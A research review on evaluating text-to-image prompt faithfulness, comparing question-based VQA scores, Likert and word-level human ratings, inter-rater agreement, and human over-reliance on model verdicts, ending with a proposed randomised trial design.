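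A dependency graph only helps if the prompt gives details about the missing object. For the prompt "two brown dogs and a bicycle", the questions are whether there are dogs, whether there are two, whether they are brown and whether there is a bicycle. Even if the VQA model makes no mistakes, a picture with two brown dogs but no bicycle scores 3/4, the same as one with two black dogs and a bicycle. No other question depends on the bicycle, so the graph doesn't change either score.

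Dependencies can also give the wrong object more weight. The prompt "two dogs beside a small, shiny, red bicycle" leads to seven questions. An image without the dogs fails three of them and scores 4/7, while an image without the bicycle fails five and scores 2/7. The bicycle counts for more because it has more adjectives, even if the user mainly wanted a picture of dogs.

Soft-TIFA's geometric mean, which the benchmark GenEval 2 uses according to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), penalizes any single failure more heavily but doesn't weight failures by severity. If five of six probabilities are 0.95 and one is 0.05, the score is 0.58 whether the low value belongs to the bicycle or to its colour. The geometric mean also increases the effect of the VQA model's own mistakes. A faithful image that would otherwise get 0.95 on every question would fall to 0.58 if the model got one badly wrong.

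Elfatairy and colleagues avoid averaging in their main measure by passing an image only if it meets every requirement. This suits a test of whether an image model can follow a prompt exactly, but it gives a picture with a blue bicycle the same failing result as a picture of an empty lawn.

Unequal weights would be the direct solution, and the Decompositional-Alignment-Score already allows them. But someone still has to choose the weights for each prompt, and what matters most to the user isn't always clear from the wording alone. A person who reads the separate answers can judge what matters most without assigning weights.

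## Do people rate more reliably when they answer the questions themselves?

Three people who look at the picture of two brown dogs on a lawn may all notice that the bicycle is missing and still rate it 2, 3 and 4, because they differ over how much a missing bicycle matters. If they answer the six questions about the prompt instead, they will probably all give three "yes" and three "no". Having raters answer questions should therefore make their judgements more consistent, even without a model's answers. The evidence mostly supports this, but the gain depends on the prompts, and consistent ratings can still be wrong.

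For a long time, few researchers checked how consistent their raters were. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation. Twenty of them included a human evaluation, and none reported inter-rater agreement.

### Clearer labels and better raters

Raters can become more consistent without a list of questions. In a pilot test by Otani and colleagues, crowd workers rated 200 images, half of them generated and half real photographs. More specific labels on the rating scale raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.26. This is a large improvement, but alpha was still low, perhaps because raters had to decide for themselves what counts as minor in labels such as "has a few minor discrepancies".

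The choice of raters mattered even more. In a second test, Otani and colleagues kept the specific labels and changed only who could take part:

| Who could take part | Alpha for prompt match | Median time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Workers with a long record of approved tasks | 0.10 | 12 seconds |
| The same, in English-speaking countries only | 0.26 | 16 seconds |
| The same, after a short skills test | 0.40 | 20 seconds |
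| Workers with the platform's "Master" status | 0.44 | 25 seconds |

The first group was the fastest and the most generous, giving generated images an average of 4.63, compared with 4.18 from the Masters. Many in that group probably weren't looking closely. A comparison of two rating forms is therefore weak evidence about the forms if different kinds of people used each one.

Raters can disagree even when they are careful. Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings per image for 13 captions on which earlier raters had disagreed. For some images, the ratings had several peaks, which suggests that groups of people understood the caption or the scale differently. The average of such ratings can be a number that hardly anyone chose. Separate questions would at least show which detail divided the raters.

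### Two values from TIFA

In Hu and colleagues' study, 20 graduate students rated images on a Likert scale and also answered TIFA's questions about them. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.67 for the Likert ratings and 0.88 for the answers.

The gap suggests that people rate more reliably when they answer the questions themselves, but the two values come from different tasks and different sets of images. The Likert ratings cover all 800 images, while the answers cover only 126. If those 126 were easy to judge, any form of rating would have produced more agreement. The Likert value also measures agreement on an overall score, rather than on single facts, and two students could agree on every fact about an image but still give it different scores.

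The kind of answer can also change alpha. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of their answers. If every question is yes/no and 70% of the answers are "yes", alpha is 0.76. If a third of the questions are instead multiple choice, with answers such as "bicycle" or "red" that vary from question to question, two answers picked at random match less often. The same 90% agreement then gives an alpha of about 0.87 if the calculation pools all the answers.

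Students giving Likert ratings had to count the missing elements rather than record a general impression, so the study in effect compared students who made their own list of elements with students who worked from a printed one. The Likert raters also saw all five images for a prompt together, which made it easier to rate them consistently. The counting and the side-by-side viewing may be why their alpha was well above the 0.48 that Otani and colleagues obtained for Likert ratings on photo captions in their main study.

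### Four forms of rating on the same images

Wiles and colleagues made a better comparison by collecting every form of rating for the same 8,000 images, with three raters per image and form. These are the alpha values for the three forms in which raters judge one image at a time:

| Prompts | Image model | Likert | Word-level | Rater-answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko(S) | Imagen | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
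| Gecko(S) | Muse | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Gecko(S) | SDXL | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Gecko(S) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Gecko(R) | Imagen | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Gecko(R) | Muse | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Gecko(R) | SDXL | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Gecko(R) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that the two detailed forms give the highest agreement. This is clearly true on Gecko(S), whose prompts each test a particular skill. The questions gave the highest agreement for all four image models, and the Likert ratings gave the lowest.

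On Gecko(R), which draws on existing prompt collections and includes much longer prompts, raters agreed more with the questions than with Likert ratings for two image models and less for the other two. Average alpha was slightly higher for the questions (0.66 against 0.64), but only because the Likert value for Stable Diffusion 1.5 was so low. Without that model, the average is 0.66 for the questions and 0.73 for the Likert ratings.

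The conclusion is firmer for word-level ratings, which beat Likert ratings in seven of the eight rows and were 0.01 behind in the other. This is probably because they don't depend on a language model to write questions. A long prompt gives the model more chances to write a vague or confusing question, but raters can always mark the words of the prompt itself.

Word-level ratings can also make raters appear to disagree when they see the same error. One prompt asked for some shirts and some pizzas, with more shirts than pizzas. All three raters seemed to agree that the number of shirts was wrong, but they marked different words. A question such as "Are there more shirts than pizzas?" would have removed that disagreement.

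Raters answered "unsure" far more often with the detailed forms. On Gecko(S), the share of unsure ratings was 2% to 4% for Likert ratings, 18% to 26% for word-level ratings and 30% to 33% for rater-answered questions. If one unsure word or answer makes the whole rating count as unsure, a form with more parts will naturally have a higher share. But if alpha is calculated without the unsure answers, the detailed forms may look more reliable than they are, because raters can skip the hardest parts.

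Side-by-side choices had the lowest agreement on average, with alpha between 0.39 and 0.60. This is surprising, since Otani and colleagues describe comparisons as easier and usually more consistent. Single-image ratings may have a higher alpha because they include many obvious cases, where raters easily agree that a picture is perfect or hopeless. When two models both do well on a prompt, a side-by-side rater has to choose based on small differences.

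Higher agreement did not make the ratings better at predicting which of two images people would prefer. In Wiles and colleagues' test, raters' answers to questions predicted the side-by-side choice 71.8% of the time, Likert ratings 71.3% and word-level ratings 70.9%. Noise in the side-by-side choices limits how well any form of rating can predict them. Still, if answering questions measured the match much more accurately, it should have beaten Likert ratings by more than half a percentage point.

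These values may not hold for newer image models, because alpha also depends on how common each answer is. If raters answer "yes" to nearly every question about a better model's images, alpha can fall even though the raters and the questions are just as good.

### What the "reliable prompts" leave out

The 71.8% and the two figures compared with it come from a subset that Wiles and colleagues call reliable prompts. They kept a prompt only if, in each of the 12 combinations of an image model and a single-image form of rating, disagreement on it was less than half the greatest disagreement on any prompt in that combination. They also dropped prompts for which every Likert rating was "unsure". Together, these rules removed nearly half of Gecko(R).

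Selecting reliable prompts raised agreement even on side-by-side choices, which were not used to make the selection. On Gecko(S), the rise was probably larger than the one given in the paper's text (0.49 to 0.54), since the values in its table average 0.55 and 0.62. The forms of rating also contradicted each other less. When all the reliable prompts were pooled, word-level ratings and rater-answered questions gave the same verdict on every pair of image models.

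However, the subset favours easy prompts. In Gecko(S), the prompts on which raters agreed most averaged 21 characters, and those on which they disagreed most averaged 82. The first group included "five cats" and "a black fish". The second included a prompt that places a bowl of soup behind a cheese platter, to the left of some wine glasses and below some crackers. That prompt is hard to check, though nothing in it is a matter of taste, and three separate questions might help a rater more there than with "a black fish".

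A clear prompt can also fail the test because raters disagree about one image. If one model gets half of the prompt right, some raters may give its image a 2 and others a 4, and the prompt drops out for all four models. The subset therefore loses some of the images that would benefit most from a more careful rating method.

### One overall question or eight small ones

Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, tried both approaches while testing a way to train image models. Their method has an image model generate several pictures per prompt, uses a VQA model and a model of visual appeal to pick the best, and trains the image model on those. They compared the image model SDXL before and after this training in two human studies:

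| | Overall question | DSG's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three of the paper's authors | External raters |
| Prompts | 200 | 1,060 |
| What they saw | Two images side by side | One image at a time |
| What they answered | Which image better matches the prompt? | About eight yes/no questions per prompt |
| Agreement | Unanimous on 42.5% of prompts | 0.684 (the coefficient is not named) |
| SDXL before training | 49.92 | 70.9% |
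| SDXL after training | 50.08 | 74.3% |

In the first study, a vote for an image counted as one point and a tie gave half a point to each. Three raters judged 200 prompts, giving 600 votes, so the difference between 50.08 and 49.92 is one vote. In the second study, the trained model did better in every category of question, and Sun and colleagues report that the improvement was statistically significant. They advise other researchers to ask detailed questions, because these produced much better agreement.

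The advice may be right, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. The second study used five times as many prompts, different raters and a different layout. The agreement figures are also on different scales. Three raters who chose at random among "left", "right" and "can't tell" would be unanimous only 11% of the time, so 42.5% is well above chance.

The near-tie may also have been reasonable. With about eight questions per image, an improvement of 3.4 percentage points is roughly a quarter of a question. For most prompts, the two pictures would have matched about equally well, and the authors mostly answered that they couldn't tell. Averaging over eight questions for each of 1,060 prompts can reveal a small difference that a person comparing two pictures would not notice.

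The second study's results also call for caution because the training selected images by how well a VQA model answered questions about them, and the study tested the trained model with similar questions. An improvement that shows up only on such questions may partly reflect what the method trained for. Having people answer the questions rules out errors in the VQA model's answers, but it doesn't address what the questions fail to cover.

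### Is the extra time worth it?

Otani and colleagues' raters took a median of 18 seconds to give one overall rating and a second rating of how real the image looked. They were paid $0.05 per task, or $0.15 per image with three raters, before any platform fees. Wiles and colleagues' raters averaged 89 seconds per rating across all four forms (2,675 hours for about 108,000 ratings). At the $10 an hour that Otani and colleagues estimate for their task, three such ratings would cost about $0.74 per image.

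The alternative to a slower form is to hire more raters for the quick one. If alpha stands in for the correlation between raters, the reliability formula for averaged ratings gives this rough comparison, based on averages over the four image models:

| Prompts | One Likert rater | Two Likert raters, averaged | One rater marking words | One rater answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gecko(S) | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
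| Gecko(R) | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

On Gecko(S), one person who answers the questions is about as reliable as two who give Likert ratings, so the questions save money if they take less than twice as long as a Likert rating. On Gecko(R), adding a second Likert rater would improve reliability more than using the questions. Marking words improves reliability almost as much as adding a second rater on both sets, and it adds only about 30 seconds. A Likert rating probably takes longer than 30 seconds, since the average across all forms is 89, so word-level ratings are probably the best value of the three.

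(The comparison is only approximate, because the alpha for questions may describe single answers rather than whole images. It also leaves out a practical advantage of words and questions, which is that they record what was wrong.)

### When raters agree on the wrong verdict

Alpha measures whether raters agree, not whether they are right. One bad question in a list can mislead all the raters at once, whereas a shared mistake on a Likert scale usually requires several people to misjudge the image in the same way.

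In an example from Wiles and colleagues, the raters' questions for the prompt "A wood carving of an owl" were whether there was an owl, whether there was a wood carving, and whether the wood carving was made of wood. If the image showed a live owl beside a carved wooden duck, every careful rater would answer "yes" three times, so they would agree perfectly and the image would get full marks. Likert raters might split between 2 and 3, but all of them would have noticed that the owl is not a carving.

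A list of questions can also give a right image and a wrong one the same score. For "A church without a steeple", the questions included whether the church had a steeple and whether the steeple was missing. If each "yes" counts as a point, a church with a steeple and a church without one both score 2/3.

The rules for answering can cause the same problem. In the second *DreamSync* study, raters had to choose "unsure" if a question assumed something false, and "unsure" earned half a point. If raters followed this rule for the picture of two dogs without a bicycle, they would answer "yes" to the three questions about the dogs, "no" to the bicycle, and "unsure" to its colour and position. They would all agree on a score of 4/6, although the picture shows only half of what the prompt describes.

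Hiring more raters doesn't help in these cases. Letting raters mark a question as invalid catches some contradictions, but none of the three owl questions looks invalid. A safer design would collect a quick overall rating along with the answers. If an image gets "yes" to every question but an overall rating of 2, somebody should check the questions.

The comparisons of rating forms described here measured how well raters agreed with each other, and raters can agree even when they all miss the same fault. To test whether answering questions makes people more accurate, researchers would need images with known faults, such as those in which Khan and colleagues planted errors to test model judges. They could then compare how many faults people find with and without a list of questions.

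## Do people judge better when they see a model's answers or marked errors?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge generated images more accurately when they see a model's answers or marked errors than when they don't. A few searches of recent preprints found no such study, but they could easily have missed one. The nearest evidence on images comes from studies of blind people who generate pictures and of experts who inspect photographs and X-rays. The rest comes from studies of text, where some aids raised people's overall accuracy but made them worse at catching the model's mistakes.

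### The nearest studies with images

*GenAssist* (Huh, Peng and Pavel, 2023) introduces a tool for blind and low-vision people who make images for sighted audiences. GPT-4 writes questions from the user's prompt, and the VQA model BLIP-2 answers them for each of four generated images. The user gets the answers in a table, along with descriptions of the images and their differences.

Twelve people tried GenAssist and a simpler interface, which gave a caption and a list of objects for each image and let them ask BLIP-2 their own questions. They rated how well they had interpreted the images on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, giving themselves 1.83 with GenAssist and 3.67 with the simpler interface. These self-ratings don't measure how many of their judgements were correct. The ratings may also reflect the descriptions more than the questions, since everyone started with the descriptions.

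GenAssist did help some people notice faults. One participant asked for a woman texting in a kitchen where the food was smoking. She learned from the descriptions that most of the pictures showed the woman smoking instead, so she changed the word to "smoldering". Five of the twelve participants revised a prompt with GenAssist, and none did with the simpler interface.

One of the researchers checked 418 of BLIP-2's answers to questions about the prompts and found 92.8% correct. A blind user can't easily tell which answers are wrong. With the simpler interface, one participant asked where the lollipop was in an image that had none, and BLIP-2 answered that it was in the man's mouth. A sighted rater would probably have noticed the mistake, so Huh and colleagues' results may not apply to people who can see the image.

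The closest experiments on marked regions use real images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes two, in which factory workers looked for defective electronic products and radiologists looked for signs of disease in chest X-rays. Participants were randomly assigned to see either a model's score alone or a heatmap of the suspected fault. The heatmaps improved performance, but both groups had help from a model, so the comparison can't show how well they would have done alone. The experiments also don't cover missing objects, such as a bicycle that the prompt asked for but the image lacks, which have no location to mark.

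*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of similar research, reports less encouraging results for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Cau and colleagues (2023) found that these maps did not make people more accurate at classifying images of digits. Alipour and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict whether a VQA model would be right, and the maps helped only when the model was wrong. Help matters most in those cases, but saliency maps don't show where an image departs from its prompt.

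### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Suppose that raters judge whether each of 100 images fully matches its prompt, and that a model's verdict is wrong on 20 of them. One group of raters works alone and another sees the model's verdicts. These invented numbers show how many images each group judges correctly:

| Raters | The 20 images the model gets wrong | The 80 images the model gets right | All 100 |
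|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model's verdicts | 14 (70%) | 64 (80%) | 78 |
| With the model's verdicts | 8 (40%) | 74 (92.5%) | 82 |

When raters see the model's answers, their overall accuracy rises from 78% to 82%, but their accuracy on the 20 images the model gets wrong falls from 70% to 40%, or from 14 correct judgments to 8. That fall is the sign of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Unassisted raters made the same mistake as the model on the other six images, so those six can't count as over-reliance.

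How much this fall matters depends on the purpose of the ratings. A developer who only wants correct verdicts is better off with the aid, since raters get 82 right with it and 78 without it. But the model alone gets 80 right without any raters, so the assisted raters add only two. If the developer has hired people to find the model's mistakes, the aid cuts the number they find by almost half.

The aid's effect on overall accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. If e is the share of images it gets wrong, and the percentages in the table stay the same, then:

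accuracy without the verdicts = 0.80 × (1 − e) + 0.70 × e

accuracy with the verdicts = 0.925 × (1 − e) + 0.40 × e

Raters do equally well with and without the model's verdicts when the model is wrong on about 29% of images. If it is wrong on 40%, raters get 76% right without its verdicts and 71.5% with them. The same aid could therefore help raters judge colours but make them worse at judging written text, where models make many more mistakes.

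### Fact-checking with and without the verdict

The most detailed evidence on over-reliance is text-based. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied people who checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their assistant was a model that worked in a way that resembles a question-based check:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
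2. It searched the web and picked out quotations that bore on each claim.
3. It reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict on it.
4. It gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

The model did this 50 times per sentence. Its final verdict was the most common one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while individual unassisted raters averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unassisted raters.

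Jain and colleagues then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the model's output, while a tenth group worked without help. Nobody was in more than one group. The table compares the main forms of help with no help, on those 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Sentences the model got right | Sentences the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
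| Search results and quotations | Better | No clear change |
| The overall verdict only | Better | Lower, but perhaps by chance |
| The overall verdict and the model's confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and all verdicts | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts were the most accurate when the model was right, at 86%. Their accuracy also fell the most when it was wrong, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled out. Search results with quotations were the only form of help that clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this help, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and raters did about as well as without help when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

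(The two figures for unassisted raters, 71.3% and 61.5%, average about 67%, not 69.3%, so at least one of them may be too low and the corresponding gain too large.)

Jain and colleagues also combined people's majority verdict on the 280 uncertain sentences with the model's verdict on the rest. This gave 89.3% with unassisted raters and 91.3% with raters who saw the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. The combined figures may be slightly too high because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

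The evidence probably doesn't account for all of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the evidence-assisted ratings came later and earlier participants could join again. In a final round with more practised raters, individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining the model with unassisted raters gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences.

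### Suggested answers and smaller tasks

Later studies tried other aids on a wider range of text tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test questions where the model's confidence was lowest, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

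Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance. It is a milder problem by the measure used here, because people who saw the model's suggestions did no worse on its errors than people without help. The second suggestion may have kept them from doing worse, since it was sometimes right when the first was wrong, though people tended to stick with the first.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a real fall. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, pairs of chatbot replies and plans that might be unsafe. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the verdict.

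One aid gave raters up to three suggested answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, the model divided the item into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers and had to supply the rest. The table shows accuracy without each aid, then with it.

| Aid and model | All items | Items the model got wrong | Items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
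| Suggested answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |

The second row has the same pattern as the invented example. Out of every 100 items, unassisted raters corrected about 13 of Gemini's errors and assisted raters about 8. The loss could matter in practice. People recognised 89.7% of a set of unsafe plans without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with suggested answers, although they got better at recognising safe plans with help.

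Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. For two of the eight sets of items, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the model's top suggestion was wrong but another was right. Among raters who chose one of the suggestions, only 11% chose the right one on the first set and 16% on the second. The raters didn't know which suggestion the model had ranked first, so they can't simply have deferred to its ranking, and perhaps the wrong answer was also the most plausible one.

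The subtasks were supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but the model often left them little to do. On the largest set, which tests knowledge of different cultures, it filled in 96% of the subtasks in advance. In 86.5% of the sessions, raters had nothing left to answer and could only review the model's answers. A list of questions about an image would work much the same way if every answer were already filled in.

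These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Shi and colleagues collected the ratings for each aid in a separate study, and their records don't show that raters were assigned to the studies at random. They also identified the model's errors from the answers it gave when working alone, which could differ from the suggestions raters saw. On two of the sets, for example, the model could search the web only when it worked alone. The size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but a fall appeared with both aids and both models.

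Subtasks can also leave out the thing people are meant to judge. When Xu and colleagues had a model divide up conversations in which an AI might be deceiving its user, it wrote subtasks about the topic, such as gardening, and none about deception. Accuracy on those items didn't change. Similarly, questions about two brown dogs and a red bicycle don't cover a cat that was wrongly added to the image.

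(The paper contradicts itself on whether raters saw the model's answers to the subtasks. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of the subtasks from that of the answers.)

### What carries over to images

A rater can often check an answer about an image by looking at the image. Checking whether a picture contains a bicycle takes a second or two, while checking a sentence about a company's history requires searching and reading. If people accept wrong answers mainly because checking is hard, over-reliance should be less common with images.

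But people don't always check a model's answers, even when checking would be enough to catch the errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Participants could check each figure against the table. Some also had to correct each figure they flagged as wrong, and this extra work made them accept more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect.

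Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or other personal details. People who were more sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. Beck and colleagues' results can't show whether people would have done better without suggestions, because everyone in the experiment saw them. But a small difference in effort can affect how many errors people report, even on a task with visible answers.

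The same could easily happen with pictures. Checking one answer is quick, but some recent methods use 18 questions per prompt, and a crowd worker who spends 12 seconds on an image won't check them all. A rater in a hurry would probably check the "no" answers, since those point to faults. But if the VQA model answers "yes" too often, more of its mistakes will be among the "yes" answers. In Cho and colleagues' study, for example, a rater who checked only the answers that counted against the image would have missed most of PaLI's mistakes. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a rater who doesn't check the "yes" answers will still miss any that are wrong.

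Some answers are also hard to check by looking. A rater who doesn't know what Irn-Bru looks like can't tell whether the picture shows the bottle correctly, and counting 40 birds takes patience. On questions like these, the rater depends on the model almost as much as the fact-checkers did, so the text results probably apply here too.

The success of showing evidence without verdicts is harder to transfer to images. In Jain and colleagues' study, the quotations gave raters information they didn't have. An image rater already has all the evidence and may only need help finding it. The closest equivalent would be to draw a box around the bicycle and ask "Is the bicycle red?" without giving an answer. This would help the rater find the bicycle in a crowded scene without suggesting a verdict, but it wouldn't help if the bicycle were missing.

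Questions without answers direct a rater's attention without giving a verdict, but the rater may still skip anything the questions don't cover. Similarly, a rater who sees a mark on a black dog may not look at the rest of the picture. Both aids can therefore cause raters to miss faults even when the questions and marks are correct.

Another option is to ask people only about images for which the model's confidence is low, for example when its probability for "yes" is near 0.5. This worked for Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and raters, and even the best rule for choosing between the person and the model averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone. Also, if a VQA model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for a red bicycle that isn't there, people wouldn't be asked about that image and so couldn't correct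 the error.

A person's independent judgement may still be more useful than a second model's. In Shi and colleagues' data, people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the two models' errors correlated with each other at 0.60, so a second model would have repeated more of the first one's mistakes. An aid that leads people to copy the model removes part of this advantage.

### A trial with five groups

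A randomised trial could settle most of this for images. Each rater would belong to one group only, and all groups would judge the same images:

| Group | What raters see in addition to the image and its prompt |
|---|---|
| Prompt only | Nothing |
| Questions only | Questions about the prompt, which they answer themselves |
| Questions with answers | The same questions, with a model's answers from the start |
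| Marked regions | Areas where a model predicts a mismatch |
| Answers after a first judgement | The same questions, then the model's answers once raters have given their own |

Everyone would finish by deciding whether the image shows everything in the prompt and, if it doesn't, naming what is wrong. If the groups had different final tasks, a difference between their results could come from the form of rating instead of the aid.

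Comparing the first two groups would show whether questions alone make people more accurate, not just more consistent. Raters who see answers from the start have the same questions as those who see none, so any difference between them comes from the answers. The last group tests whether showing the answers later helps. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them advice, because this makes them think about the problem first. A rater who has already noted that there is no bicycle may be less willing to accept a model's "yes".

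The last group also lets researchers count how often the model's answers correct a rater's verdict and how often they mislead the rater. Suppose raters change 100 verdicts after seeing the answers, and 70 changes correct a mistake while 30 introduce one. The net gain is 40 correct verdicts. If raters saw the answers from the start, researchers couldn't identify the 30 introduced mistakes, because they wouldn't know what the raters had thought before.

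Some of the images could come straight from image models, and others could have planted errors like Khan and colleagues'. Missing objects, wrong attributes and additions such as the cat should be separate categories, since marked regions might help with wrong attributes and additions but not with missing objects. The set should also include enough faithful images to reveal false alarms.

For the natural images, a separate panel would decide what is wrong, with plenty of time and no access to the model's answers. *GenOlympiad* (2026) used a similar precaution to test a model judge. Three people answered each of 365 questions about generated images without seeing the model's answers, and their majority verdict matched the model's 95.3% of the time. If they had seen the answers, some of that agreement might have come from copying. (GenOlympiad's test concerned the judge's accuracy, so it can't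 show whether its answers would have helped the people.)

Agreement between raters would be a poor measure of success. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same suggestion may agree because they share its errors. The main results should be overall accuracy, accuracy on the model's errors and time per image. The model's errors should also be divided into missed faults and false alarms, because raters may catch one kind much more often than the other.

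Such a trial would have to be fairly large. Each group would need about 350 judgements of images the model gets wrong to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in raters' accuracy on those images from 70% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. That means about 1,750 judgements per group in total if the model is wrong on 20% of images, and about 7,000 if it is wrong on 5%. The real numbers would be higher, because several judgements would come from the same rater or concern the same image. Including a larger share of images the model gets wrong would reduce the number of judgements needed, but raters might notice that the model was often wrong and trust it less than they would in ordinary use.

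Given Beck and colleagues' result, rejecting the model's answers should take no more clicks than accepting them, and the form should not preselect them. Otherwise the trial would partly measure how much effort people are willing to put in.

Finally, the same people should take part in several sessions. In Jain and colleagues' study, the evidence helped raters early on but made no clear difference once they had more practice. A single-session trial could find a benefit that experienced raters would not get.
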